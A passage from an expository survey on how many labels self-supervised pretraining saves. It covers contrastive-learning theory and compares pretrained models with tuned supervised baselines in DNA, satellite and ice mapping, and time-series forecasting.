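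Lee and colleagues call exact independence a strong assumption that rarely holds. Two halves of a building share a style and a viewpoint as well as the label "building". They therefore allowed for other shared factors with m possible values and for some remaining dependence. With the main features selected, and leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound becomes

error ≲ σ²km/n + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β²

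Here ε_CI measures the remaining dependence, ε_pre measures how far the model is from the best possible prediction, and β measures how strongly the hidden part is related to the label and the shared factors. Like the 0.03 in the worked example, the second term does not shrink as labels are added.

Shared factors can increase the number of labels needed. If two halves of a scan share one of five scanner types and one of ten age bands as well as a two-way diagnosis, there are 100 possible combinations instead of 2. By this formula, reaching an error of 0.05 would take about 2,000 labels instead of 40.

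### Chains of similar images

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) drops the independence assumption. It treats all possible augmented views as points in a graph and links two views if they could come from the same image. Views of two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of views of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. There should be hardly any such chains between views of a bulldog and views of a cat.

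Their version of the contrastive loss recovers the main patterns of connection in this graph. If the label rarely changes along a link, it is nearly a weighted sum of those patterns, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. The probe's error is at most about

α/ρ²

leaving out constants and logarithms. The quantity α is the error rate of the best possible guess of the label from a single view, and ρ measures how well connected each cluster of views is internally. The encoder must have more than twice as many features as there are clusters. A later task may merge clusters, for instance by putting all breeds of dog in one class.

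HaoChen and colleagues also proved a bound for limited data, in which the number of labels needed depends on the number of features and classes but not on the complexity of the encoder. The encoder's complexity affects only the number of unlabelled images needed. This result is central to the theoretical case for label efficiency because it means the complicated part of the model can be learned from unlabelled data.

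### Why the encoder's design matters

All these contrastive guarantees depend on how low the loss is, whatever kind of network achieved it. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, objected that very different features can have the same loss. In an artificial example, the label depended on a few of the input's coordinates and the augmentation rescaled the rest. Two sets of features both reached the lowest possible loss, 4.939, but one allowed perfect classification and the other only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A linear encoder had a higher loss than a small neural network (5.134 compared with 5.039) but also a higher accuracy (99.5% compared with 74.1%).

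They then tested whether views of different photographs overlap, as the chains require. For each class in the CIFAR-10 image set, a network identified which of 5,000 photographs an augmented view came from with more than 99.5% accuracy, so overlap among these photographs is very rare. This does not quite refute HaoChen and colleagues, because their graph includes every possible image, and unseen photographs might still link the 5,000.

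In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each photograph so that no two photographs could share a view. Two kinds of network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, used these pixels to achieve a very low contrastive loss, but their features were almost useless for classification. A ResNet, which is a convolutional network, ignored the pixels and still classified well. Contrastive learning succeeded here because of the network's built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, which the earlier theorems leave out. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) extends the theory to include these biases, showing that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others.

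This makes an encoder's success on photographs weak evidence that the features it tends to learn will suit brain scans or radar. Identifying marks in the data, such as a patient number printed on an X-ray, might act like the added pixels.

### Assumptions that may fail in specialised fields

Some classes differ only in a tiny detail, such as a small lesion, and a crop that cuts it out leaves a view that no longer shows the diagnosis. When ρ is 0.1, α/ρ² is 0.01 if the best guess from a view is wrong once in 10,000 times. It rises to 1 if the guess is wrong once in 100 times, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Reconstruction has a similar problem, because a hidden patch that seldom contains the lesion is only weakly related to the diagnosis. That makes β small, and halving β quadruples the part of the error bound that more labels cannot reduce.

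The theorem of Arora and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee when some classes are rare. The guarantee covers an average that gives common classes more weight, so the features can separate a rare disease badly while the average stays good. If the only hidden classes were healthy and diseased, and 5% of the images were diseased, two random images would come from the same class 90.5% of the time. The bound would then multiply any excess contrastive loss by 1/(1 − 0.905), or about 10.5.

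Labels can also depend on information outside the input. A pathologist may take a tumour's subtype from a genetic test, and a surveyor may identify a crop that looks the same as its neighbour in satellite images. HaoChen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the label to be almost fully recoverable from a view. Linear regression allows them by treating the missing information as noise. If σ² rises from 1 to 4, the worked example needs 80,000 labels with raw features and 2,000 with learned ones, so the ratio is still 0.025. Pretraining can therefore still reduce the number of labels needed, although it cannot supply the missing information.

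### A gain that should fade

If the theory is right, pretraining should help most when labels are few, and the gain should shrink as labels are added, which experiments can test. In the worked example, the advantage of the learned features is 990/n − 0.03, where n is the number of labels. It is 0.168 at 5,000 labels, 0.020 at 20,000, zero at 33,000 and negative beyond that.

Early results on photographs fit the prediction. *Selfie* (2019), a method that pretrains by filling in masked patches, raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 percentage points when the model had 20% of the labels and by 0.1 points when it had all of them. *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020) measured the benefit as the number of labels saved and found that it tended to fall when labels were ample. However, one study of brain recordings found gains that grew with more labels.

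Fine-tuning changes the prediction because labels can restore information that pretraining discarded. The 0.03 therefore need not be permanent, which is why Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning. But by the simple count, training the many extra weights should require many more labels.

Theory suggests that starting from good pretrained weights can reduce the number of labels needed. Declèves and Boursier (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a very simple network in which the pretrained weights indicate which features are likely to matter. When that indication was clean and had the right signs, ordinary fine-tuning needed about as many labels as a method explicitly given the features to favour. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, proved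 that better pretrained models need fewer labels when the method adjusts only a small part of the model or adds a small part to it.

With enough labels, a model trained from scratch should catch up with a fine-tuned one and overtake a frozen one. But fine-tuned models can fall behind too. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reports signs that pretrained weights can "ossify", becoming poor at absorbing new information when data for the new task is plentiful. In *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023), pretrained models started ahead on PCBA, a collection of laboratory tests of molecules, but improved more slowly, and models trained from scratch overtook them at about 40,000 examples.

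## Measuring label savings against a well-tuned supervised model

To measure how many labels pretraining saves, researchers adapt the pretrained model with growing subsets of the labelled data and train a supervised baseline on the same subsets. They score every version on the same test cases and plot the scores against the number of labels, which gives one learning curve per model. At a given score, the horizontal gap between the curves is the number of labels saved, and the label-efficiency ratio is the pretrained model's label count divided by the baseline's.

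*nnFoundation* (2026) provides such curves for a model that outlines structures in 3D medical scans. The baseline is the same network trained from random weights. The Dice scores are averages over six datasets, with three training runs on each. The last two columns are estimates based on linear interpolation between the baseline's points.

| Labelled cases | Dice, pretrained | Dice, random start | Cases the baseline needs to match the pretrained score | Ratio |
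|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.503 | 13 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.640 | 0.611 | 36 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 56 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.754 | 0.733 | more than 100 | unknown |

With 20 cases, pretraining adds only 0.029 to the Dice score, but the baseline needs about 16 more cases to reach the same score. Where the curves are flat, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in labels. This also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in score. If the baseline had scored 0.638 with 40 cases instead of 0.648, the ratio in the second row would be 0.48 instead of 0.56.

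The count should include the labels used for tuning. Anyone who trains a network has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The usual way is to compare scores on a separate set of labelled cases, the validation set. Suppose a pretrained model reaches the target score with 300 training labels and the baseline needs 1,000, a ratio of 0.3. If both sides also used 500 labelled cases for tuning, the true ratio is

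(300 + 500) / (1,000 + 500) = 0.53

The pretrained model still saves 700 labels, but that is now 47% of the total instead of 70%. A clinic with only 300 labelled cases could not repeat the result if finding the right settings took another 500.

### Choices that change the ratio

The apparent saving depends partly on whether the baseline starts from random or ImageNet weights. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested both kinds on nine satellite classification tasks. A network with random starting weights averaged 73.76, and one with ImageNet weights averaged 76.69. The best satellite foundation model, DOFA-Large, averaged 78.80, which is 5.0 points above the random-weight baseline and 2.1 above the ImageNet one. The two baselines also differed in size and design, so the starting weights may explain only part of the gap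 between them. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which concerns dividing cells in tissue images, uses the harder comparison, with four supervised networks that all start from ImageNet weights.

Tuning can matter just as much. When Xu and colleagues adapted a standard network to each satellite task, its average score rose from 73.97 to 77.85. The same issue arises with EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity). A fair comparison requires similar tuning effort on both sides, because a carefully tuned baseline can also make a carelessly tuned pretrained model look bad.

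The ratio also depends on whether the pretrained encoder stays frozen. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch on small images of cells. The pretrained models performed better when the labelled images were capped at 512 or fewer. Several convolutional networks matched the frozen encoders at caps of about 2,000 to 4,000, but did not consistently beat encoders whose last layer had been fine-tuned. A vision transformer built for the task outperformed the pretrained models at moderate amounts of data. Fine-tuning does not always help. In *FoMoH* (2025), a test of models pretrained on health records, it did not consistently close the gap to supervised baselines even with 100,000 training samples, and it made predictions worse for some rare conditions.

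A percentage alone doesn't show how many labels a test used. In the benchmark on dividing cells, models were trained on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the data. One percent is 10,000 labels in a dataset of a million, which is more than many clinics will ever have, but only 20 in a dataset of 2,000. Someone with 200 labelled cases needs to know how the models compare at 200 labels, whatever percentage of a benchmark that is.

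The pretraining data may also contain the test data. For medical scans, this usually means the model has seen the test images without their diagnoses, which may still give it an advantage. The problem is worse for forecasting, because a series of past measurements contains the values the model has to predict. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites an audit of 401 datasets that researchers had used to test 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's pretraining data.

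That figure does not mean that each model had seen 94% of its tests. *TS-ICL* (2026) reports that the pretraining data of one forecaster, Toto-1.0, overlapped with 8% of the tasks in a common benchmark. To check whether such overlap matters, *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared errors before and after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models. The language models' errors were about 13% higher after the cutoff, while those of two dedicated forecasting models, whose documented training data excluded both periods, changed by less than 2%.

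### A test in three fields

Xu and colleagues tested whether pretrained models in specialised fields beat supervised models trained only on each task's own data. They covered 18 DNA tasks, nine satellite-image tasks and 28 forecasting tasks (seven datasets with four forecast lengths each). Many earlier papers had compared new pretrained models mainly with other pretrained models.

Designing a network by hand for every task would have taken too long, so they automated the work. Their procedure for DNA and satellite images, DASHA, has four steps:

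1. Start with a standard convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters along the DNA sequence or across the image.
2. For each layer, choose the size of the filter and the spacing between the positions it reads. A filter with three weights and a spacing of four reads positions 1, 5 and 9, so it spans nine letters of DNA with only three weights.
3. Try 200 combinations of training settings and stop the weaker ones early.
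4. Train the resulting network in full and select the best version on validation data.

For DNA, DASHA applies these steps to two kinds of network, a wide ResNet and a UNet, and keeps whichever scores better on the validation data.

For forecasting they used Auto-AR, a tuned version of autoregression. This classical method predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of its last L values:

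x̂_{t+1} = a₀ + a₁x_t + a₂x_{t−1} + … + a_L x_{t−L+1}

A statistical test first determines whether Auto-AR models the values themselves or the changes between them. Auto-AR then chooses L using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of weights, and fits the weights to the data. With L at its usual maximum of 512, the model has 513 parameters.

Long histories were crucial. Auto-ARIMA, a widely used automatic method from the same family, usually uses about the last five steps. In hourly data, five steps do not reach the same hour of the previous day, while 512 steps cover three weeks. Auto-ARIMA's average error was 0.896, compared with 0.551 for Auto-AR.

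The table compares the two procedures with the leading pretrained models, using all the training data and then a random 20% of it (the most recent 20% for forecasting). Higher scores are better for DNA and satellite images, and lower errors are better for forecasting.

| Field | Model | All training data | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (score) | **DASHA, supervised** | 0.761 | 0.595 |
| | Caduceus-PH | 0.725 | 0.610 |
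| | HyenaDNA-1K | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| | Nucleotide Transformer | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| Satellite images (score) | **DASHA, supervised** | 77.85 | 71.49 |
| | DOFA-Large | 78.80 | 74.26 |
| | CROMA-Large | 78.03 | 73.13 |
| | SatMAE-Large | 77.75 | 70.96 |
| Forecasting (error) | **Auto-AR, supervised** | 0.551 | 0.559 |
| | TTM | 0.538 | 0.549 |
| | S²IP-LLM | 0.545 | 0.564 |
| | MOMENT | 0.550 | 0.594 |

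With all the training data, DASHA beat every pretrained DNA model overall, but its lead came from the ten of 18 tasks that concern histone modifications, which are chemical changes to the proteins that DNA wraps around. On these, DASHA averaged 0.69 and Caduceus-PH 0.64. On the other eight, the Nucleotide Transformer was slightly ahead, with 0.858 against DASHA's 0.846. The overall result depended on tuning, because a plain wide ResNet averaged 0.694 across all 18 tasks, and with that baseline Caduceus-PH would have won.

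In satellite imaging, DASHA scored higher than eight of eleven pretrained models, and the best pretrained model beat it by about one point. Some of the pretrained models accept only a fixed set of spectral bands, so Xu and colleagues filled missing bands with zeros and dropped extra ones. This may have hurt the pretrained models on two tasks. With those tasks excluded, CROMA-Large scored 79.06 and DASHA scored 78.00.

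In forecasting, TTM had a slightly lower error than Auto-AR but used 5 million parameters, compared with Auto-AR's 513. The main comparison left out Toto, which was not publicly available at the time. On six of the datasets, Toto's average error was 0.505 and Auto-AR's was 0.534, a gap that came mostly from one dataset on which Toto did far better.

With 20% of the data, two pretrained models beat the supervised one on DNA tasks, two on satellite imaging and one on forecasting. A figure caption counts only one in satellite imaging, but both DOFA-Large and CROMA-Large scored higher than DASHA. Xu and colleagues conclude that supervised models remain competitive when data is limited. The scores support this, but they look more favourable to pretraining when converted into the number of labels saved.

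With two points per curve, the ratio is only a rough estimate. The Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.656 with 20% of the DNA labels. DASHA would need about 36% to 49% to match that, depending on whether we interpolate between its two points on a logarithmic or a linear scale, so the ratio is between 0.40 and 0.55. With all the labels, the Nucleotide Transformer reached 0.700, which DASHA would reach with 55% to 71% of them, so the ratio rises to between 1.4 and 1.8. The pretrained model therefore needed fewer labels than DASHA when labels were scarce, but more when they were plentiful. Theory predicts this crossover for features that lose some relevant information, although these models were fine-tuned.

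For DOFA-Large, the ratio at 20% is between 0.36 and 0.50. In forecasting, TTM had a lower error (0.549) with a fifth of the data than Auto-AR had with all of it (0.551), so the ratio is below 0.2. The difference in error looks negligible, but extra data improves Auto-AR so little that it cannot match TTM.

The comparison was not perfectly even. For DNA, Xu and colleagues took the pretrained models' scores from earlier publications and assumed that their developers had tuned them well. For satellite images, they fine-tuned the models themselves but tried only four learning rates for each, compared with 200 combinations of settings for DASHA. But they also followed earlier papers in using no validation set for the pretrained satellite models, which they regard as a disadvantage for DASHA. Developing and tuning DASHA for satellite images took less computing time, at 29 GPU-hours, than tuning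 the leading pretrained models, which took 58 to 82, not counting their pretraining.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classification and forecasting, and that scientists also use DNA models to explore data. They also note that people usually argue for pretraining when data is scarce, while most benchmarks provide plenty. Even their 20% test used about 1,100 to 14,000 labels for each DNA or satellite task, whereas the FOMO25 brain-scan competition offered as few as 21 labelled cases. Few-label satellite benchmarks and tests of newer DNA models therefore provide more direct evidence on the claim about scarce labels. No point-by-point reply to the study appears to have been published.

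### Forecasting data newer than the models

Forecasting needs no expert labels, because each new value in the series serves as the label, but past data may be scarce. A shop that opened two years ago has only 24 monthly sales figures, too few to train a large network. Pretrained forecasters are usually used zero-shot, so the natural comparison is with a method fitted to the series itself.

Testing them on data that did not exist during pretraining prevents them from having memorised the answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, started all forecasts on 1 January 2026. They compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset. The score is the mean absolute scaled error:

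MASE = mean |y_t − ŷ_t| / mean |y_t − y_{t−m}|

The score divides the forecast's average error by the average error, over the past data, of repeating the value from m steps earlier, such as the same hour of the previous day. A lower score is better. The table gives the lowest error in each group of methods.

| Data | Pretrained | Classical | Trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | **0.689** | 0.928 | 0.870 |
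| Wikipedia page views, weekly | **1.073** | 1.499 | 1.202 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | **0.620** | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Weather, hourly | **1.043** | 1.191 | 1.093 |
| Air quality, hourly | **0.895** | 1.024 | 0.903 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.155 | **1.045** | 1.227 |
| Exchange rates, daily | **2.390** | 2.405 | 2.539 |

Pretrained models ranked first on five of the seven datasets. On electricity, the classical Theta method ranked first, although the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was reliably better than any other. The size of the advantage again depends on the baseline. On air quality, the best pretrained model's error was 13% below that of the best classical method but only 1% below that of N-BEATS, a neural network trained on the dataset.

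The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the pretraining data of Google's TimesFM models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore checked whether familiarity with this kind of data helped. On Wikipedia data, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on average than Amazon's Chronos models, but only 0.09 places better on the other datasets. The effect is modest and could have another cause, but it suggests that testing on newer data rules out memorised answers without showing how a model will do on an unfamiliar kind of series.

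Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model was published before the forecasts began, but Jain and Sen (2026) announced Google's newest model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Its documented page-view data ends in November 2023, so it was probably not trained on the test values, but its release date does not guarantee this. Without TimesFM-3, pretrained models would still have the lowest errors on the same five datasets.

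Live benchmarks collect each forecast before the outcome exists. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. In an early snapshot from February 2026, pretrained models took the top four places. However, the baselines suited the data poorly, since every statistical method had a larger typical error than always forecasting zero.

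*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pretrained models on ten live datasets, including weather, river levels and cryptocurrency prices. By average rank on root mean squared error, seven of the eight beat all four classical baselines, and Toto-1.0 came last. The ranking changed when the score covered the whole range of predicted outcomes. Chronos-2, which led three fixed benchmarks on that measure, fell close to the bottom of the pretrained models. Neither live benchmark included a neural network trained on the target data, so the advantage they show over simple methods may not hold against the strongest supervised ones.

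TimesFM-3 does not always beat classical methods, although Google reports that it significantly outperforms other forecasting models on major benchmarks. Ebrahim and colleagues used it to forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. Its average error (MASE) was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for AutoARIMA, an automatic version of the classical ARIMA method, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that finished fifth to seventh, and worse than the top four.

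They also shortened the M4 histories, which gives a learning curve for forecasting. The last column shows the error of the averaged forecasts from three classical methods (Theta, exponential smoothing and AutoARIMA).

| Past months available | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | Three classical methods averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | **1.046** | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| 48 | 0.961 | 1.019 | **0.955** |
| 96 | **0.942** | 0.979 | 0.947 |
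| Full history (median 281) | **0.929** | 0.939 | **0.929** |

With 24 months of history, TimesFM-3 did as well as AutoARIMA would with about 44, a ratio of 0.55. The averaged forecasts would need about 33 months to match it, a ratio of 0.74. With 48 months or more, TimesFM-3 and the averaged forecasts performed about equally well. The M4 data is old and public, so some of the model's advantage could come from having been trained on it, although Google's documentation indicates that the pretraining data excluded it.

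Simulated series, which no model can have seen in training, help to explain the advantage with short histories. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known processes. With only two years of data from a process with a yearly cycle, AutoARIMA never fitted a seasonal pattern, and its MASE was 2.28, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3. With four or more years, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. For 12-month forecasts, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method across all nine processes and four history lengths, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in some case. A pretrained forecaster may therefore be a safe choice when nobody knows which classical method suits the data. But on the yearly-cycle series, repeating last year's values beat TimesFM-3 at every history length, though this method requires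 knowing that the cycle lasts 12 months, which TimesFM-3 had to infer from the data.

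## Satellite and aerial images

Satellite imaging is the standard example of a field with plenty of data and few labels. Europe's Copernicus satellites photograph the land every few days, and anyone can download the images for free. By 2024 the archive held more than 66 petabytes, according to *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024). The labels that exist cover the world unevenly. The paper cites a survey in which 39% of labelled datasets focused on Europe or North America, 5% on Africa and 4% on South America.

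Models trained on labels from one region often perform badly in another. In one PANGAEA test, models learned to map land cover in part of China and then mapped a different region. The best model's mIoU fell from 69.2% to 36.5%, and that of a network trained from random weights fell from 60.5% to 30.1%. A change in the mix of classes probably explains some of the drop, since five of the rarer classes did not occur in the new region. Even so, anyone who maps a new region will usually want new labels.

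### PANGAEA with all, half and a tenth of the labels

PANGAEA compares 12 pretrained models on 11 mapping tasks. Ten are self-supervised. The other two are SatlasNet, which learned from human labels, and RemoteCLIP, which learned from images paired with text. PANGAEA freezes the encoders and trains only a decoder, the network that turns features into a map.

The two supervised baselines, a vision transformer and a U-Net, start from random weights. A U-Net is a convolutional network that compresses an image and then expands it into a map, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Each cell in the table gives the U-Net's score followed by the best pretrained model's. The scores are mIoU in percent, except for biomass, where the number is an error and lower is better.

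| Task | All labels | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars, United States | **84.5** / 83.6 | **82.4** / 81.5 | 79.5 / **83.4** |
| Marine pollution, worldwide | 54.8 / **67.6** | 43.9 / **63.4** | 24.3 / **32.4** |
| Crop types, France | 31.6 / **36.2** | 30.3 / **35.7** | 29.5 / **36.6** |
| Floods, worldwide | **91.4** / 90.9 | **90.9** / 90.6 | **88.6** / 87.2 |
| Building damage, worldwide | 58.7 / **60.7** | 56.6 / **59.5** | 46.8 / **56.1** |
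| Land cover, China | 60.5 / **69.2** | 55.4 / **65.9** | 52.6 / **56.2** |
| Land cover, worldwide | **39.5** / 39.3 | 35.1 / **39.2** | 35.6 / **39.2** |
| Crop types, South Sudan | 47.6 / **54.0** | 36.3 / **42.5** | 13.9 / **38.4** |
| Urban change, worldwide | 62.1 / **63.0** | 46.8 / **61.2** | 46.1 / **49.8** |
| Small farms, Southeast Asia | **46.3** / 27.2 | **45.0** / 29.3 | 34.8 / **38.5** |
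| Forest biomass, Finland (error) | **35.7** / 36.1 | **36.7** / 37.3 | 40.4 / **39.4** |

The best pretrained model for each task beats the U-Net on six tasks with all the labels, on seven with half of them and on ten with a tenth. This count favours pretraining because the best of 12 models is chosen after the test scores are known. Seven different models account for the ten wins.

A user has to choose one model in advance. CROMA, the strongest overall with a tenth of the labels, beats the U-Net on three, five and six tasks in the three comparisons. Across all 132 pairings of a pretrained model with a task, the pretrained model beats the U-Net in 27 (20%) with all the labels and 41 (31%) with a tenth, so the U-Net still wins most pairings when labels are few.

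These counts explain why researchers read the benchmark differently. Marsocci and colleagues see a shift towards pretrained models because, as labels become scarcer, the U-Net's number of top-two finishes falls from six to four to two, while CROMA's rises from two to four to six. Romero and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that pretrained models do not consistently beat supervised ones, even with 10% of the labels. Both are right, since the balance does shift but no single pretrained model is a safe replacement for a U-Net.

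The results here also depend on the choice of baseline. With a tenth of the labels, the vision transformer trained from random weights beat every pretrained model on French crops, Chinese land cover and small farms. The best pretrained model beat the better of the two baselines on five, six and seven tasks.

Some scores are also hard to believe because they rise when labels are removed. CROMA's score on small farms rises from 25.7 to 28.2 to 38.5 as the labels are cut, and SpectralGPT maps burn scars better with a tenth of the labels (83.4) than with all of them (80.5). These two wins may be due to chance or to a problem in the test.

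When Romero and colleagues used the benchmark's published code to rerun parts of it with 10% of the labels, some results changed a great deal. The MAE model scored 33.9 on marine pollution instead of 18.4, and 78.8 on floods instead of 84.8. This may be partly because the reruns used a different random tenth of the labels. With so few labels, differences of a few points between models therefore mean little unless someone repeats the runs.

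### Ice and snow

Labels are especially expensive in polar regions and high mountains, and the usual pretraining collections contain few images of either. *Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) applied the PANGAEA procedure to six mapping tasks involving ice, snow and glacial lakes. It tested the same 12 models plus TerraMind, which learns by predicting one kind of satellite data from another.

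With all the labels and the foundation models' encoders frozen, the U-Net trained from random weights had the highest average mIoU, at 69.31% against 67.86% for TerraMind. Resampling the test scenes gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.98 points for the difference. With a tenth of the labels, the U-Net fell to sixth place with 59.65%, and DOFA, which uses the wavelength of each band to adapt to different sensors, came first with 63.35%.

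Kaushik and colleagues also report that the pretrained models kept 92.5% of their full-label performance on average, while the U-Net kept 86.1%. The share kept is the score with few labels divided by the score with all of them:

- Average of the 13 pretrained models: 56.93 / 61.56 = 92.5%
- U-Net: 59.65 / 69.31 = 86.1%

With a tenth of the labels, the U-Net lost more, but it started so much higher that it still finished 2.7 points above the average pretrained model. The self-distillation model S12-DINO kept the largest share of its score, 94.6%, but that left it at only 54.5%. Scores are the more useful comparison for someone who needs a map, because a weak model can keep a large share of a low score.

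The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table compares DOFA with the U-Net when both have a tenth of the labels. The last two columns give estimates of how many labelled tiles the U-Net would need to match DOFA, interpolated between the U-Net's two scores on a logarithmic and a linear scale.

| Task | Labelled tiles | U-Net | DOFA | Tiles the U-Net needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
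| Sea ice | 46 | **14.2** | 13.7 | fewer than 46 | above 1 |
| Calving fronts | 50 | 36.5 | **47.2** | 145 to 260 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| Debris-covered ice | 150 | **72.0** | 71.4 | fewer than 150 | above 1 |
| Glacial lakes, colour images | 1,440 | 81.4 | **88.2** | 6,700 to 10,100 | 0.14 to 0.21 |
| Glacial lakes, 11 data layers | 1,530 | **75.4** | 73.1 | fewer than 1,530 | above 1 |
| Ice shelves | 4,242 | 78.4 | **86.5** | more than 42,424 | below 0.1 |

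The number of labels does not explain which model does better. DOFA is far ahead on ice shelves, with more than 4,000 labelled tiles, and slightly behind on debris-covered ice, with 150. The type of input may matter more. The debris task and the second lake task include terrain data, which the U-Net can use in full but several of the pretrained models cannot accept. The U-Net also processes each tile whole, while the pretrained models process windows of 120 to 224 pixels.

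On radar images of calving fronts, where glaciers break off into the sea, the best models with 50 labelled scenes were RemoteCLIP (55.0), Scale-MAE and GFM-Swin (both about 53). This was surprising because none of them had been pretrained on radar images. What they had learned about edges and textures in optical images apparently carried over.

Pretraining did not make the models accurate on rare classes. Even with all the labels, no model with a frozen encoder exceeded an IoU of 5.5% on any of the three rarest kinds of sea ice, which matter for navigation. TerraMind had the highest sea-ice score, 33.3%, but almost all of it came from open water and the two more common ice types.

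### Decoders, layers and fine-tuning

Both benchmarks use one decoder and, in their main comparisons, frozen encoders. Romero and colleagues varied these choices for six pretrained models and added a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which they adapted to accept 13 spectral bands. The scores below are mIoU with 10% of the labels and a light decoder that combines features from several layers.

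| Model | French crops, frozen | French crops, fine-tuned | Floods, frozen | Floods, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 36.2 | 41.4 | **84.8** | 82.2 |
| MAE | 35.1 | 40.4 | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| DINO | 38.7 | 42.9 | 80.3 | **84.7** |
| Prithvi | 34.9 | 36.4 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| CROMA | 38.6 | 43.3 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| TerraMind | **40.6** | **45.6** | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 23.9 | 41.0 | 80.7 | 84.4 |

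In flood mapping, fine-tuning moves DINO from last to first among the six satellite models and MoCo from first to fifth. In crop classification, it improves every model, and TerraMind stays first. Telling 18 crops apart is harder than separating water from land, which may be why further training of the encoder helps more with crops.

Fine-tuning changes the ImageNet model's results the most. With its encoder frozen, the model trails the average satellite model by 13 points on crops. After fine-tuning, it trails by less than a point, and on floods it comes second overall. Testing with frozen encoders can therefore make satellite pretraining look much more valuable than it is to someone who can fine-tune. The comparison is slightly uneven because the ImageNet encoder is almost four times as large as those of MoCo, MAE and DINO.

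The decoder and the layer it reads matter less. UPerNet, the decoder in PANGAEA and Cryo-Bench, has 31 to 39 million weights with these encoders and combines features from four depths. A smaller decoder, with 1.5 to 6.2 million weights, reads a single layer. On French crops, the small decoder averaged 36.0 when it read a layer about two thirds of the way through the encoder and 35.4 when it read the last layer, while UPerNet averaged 35.2. On floods, the small decoder scored 84.4 when it read a layer halfway through, compared with 82.8 for UPerNet. With all the flood labels, UPerNet was slightly ahead.

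In linear probes on single layers, the information a task needs was easiest to read from the middle of the encoder for most of the models, which may explain why the last layer is not always best. TerraMind was an exception, as its features kept improving up to the last layer on nearly every task.

Combining images from several dates, instead of using a single date, affected the crop maps far more than any of these choices and raised the average score by 23.8 points. Crops that look alike in one month can look different in another.

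Fine-tuning results also depend heavily on the learning rate. RemoteCLIP scored 25.3% on calving fronts with Cryo-Bench's default rate and 58.9% with a rate ten times smaller. When Kaushik and colleagues chose the rate for each model on validation data, four pretrained models reached or passed the U-Net's average of 69.31%, led by TerraMind with 70.89%.

That comparison uses the U-Net's score at the default rate. If its rates were also chosen using the validation data, the U-Net would average 67.7%, and seven pretrained models would beat it. Almost all of the drop comes from sea ice, where tuning on the 51 validation scenes found the best rate for only 40% of the models. All of this tuning used the full set of labels, which someone with 50 labelled scenes would not have.

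### Baselines that start from ImageNet

A habitat study in the Austrian Alps shows how a single baseline can mislead. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025, revised November 2026), Kristen, Kulmer and Hirschmugl fine-tuned five pretrained models on aerial photographs and height data from Gesäuse National Park. The models learned 23 habitat classes from a 2013 expert map and then had to detect changes by 2019. The baselines were two U-Nets with ImageNet weights, one with a convolutional encoder and one with a transformer encoder.

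All five pretrained models beat the convolutional U-Net, which had an mIoU of 16.4% over the nine change classes, but so did the transformer U-Net, with 20.9%. Four of the pretrained models scored about the same as the transformer U-Net, between 20.4% and 21.0%. The fifth, Clay v1.0, scored 23.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the transformer U-Net ran from 0.1 to 4.5 points. Clay also needed about 45 times as much computation per image.

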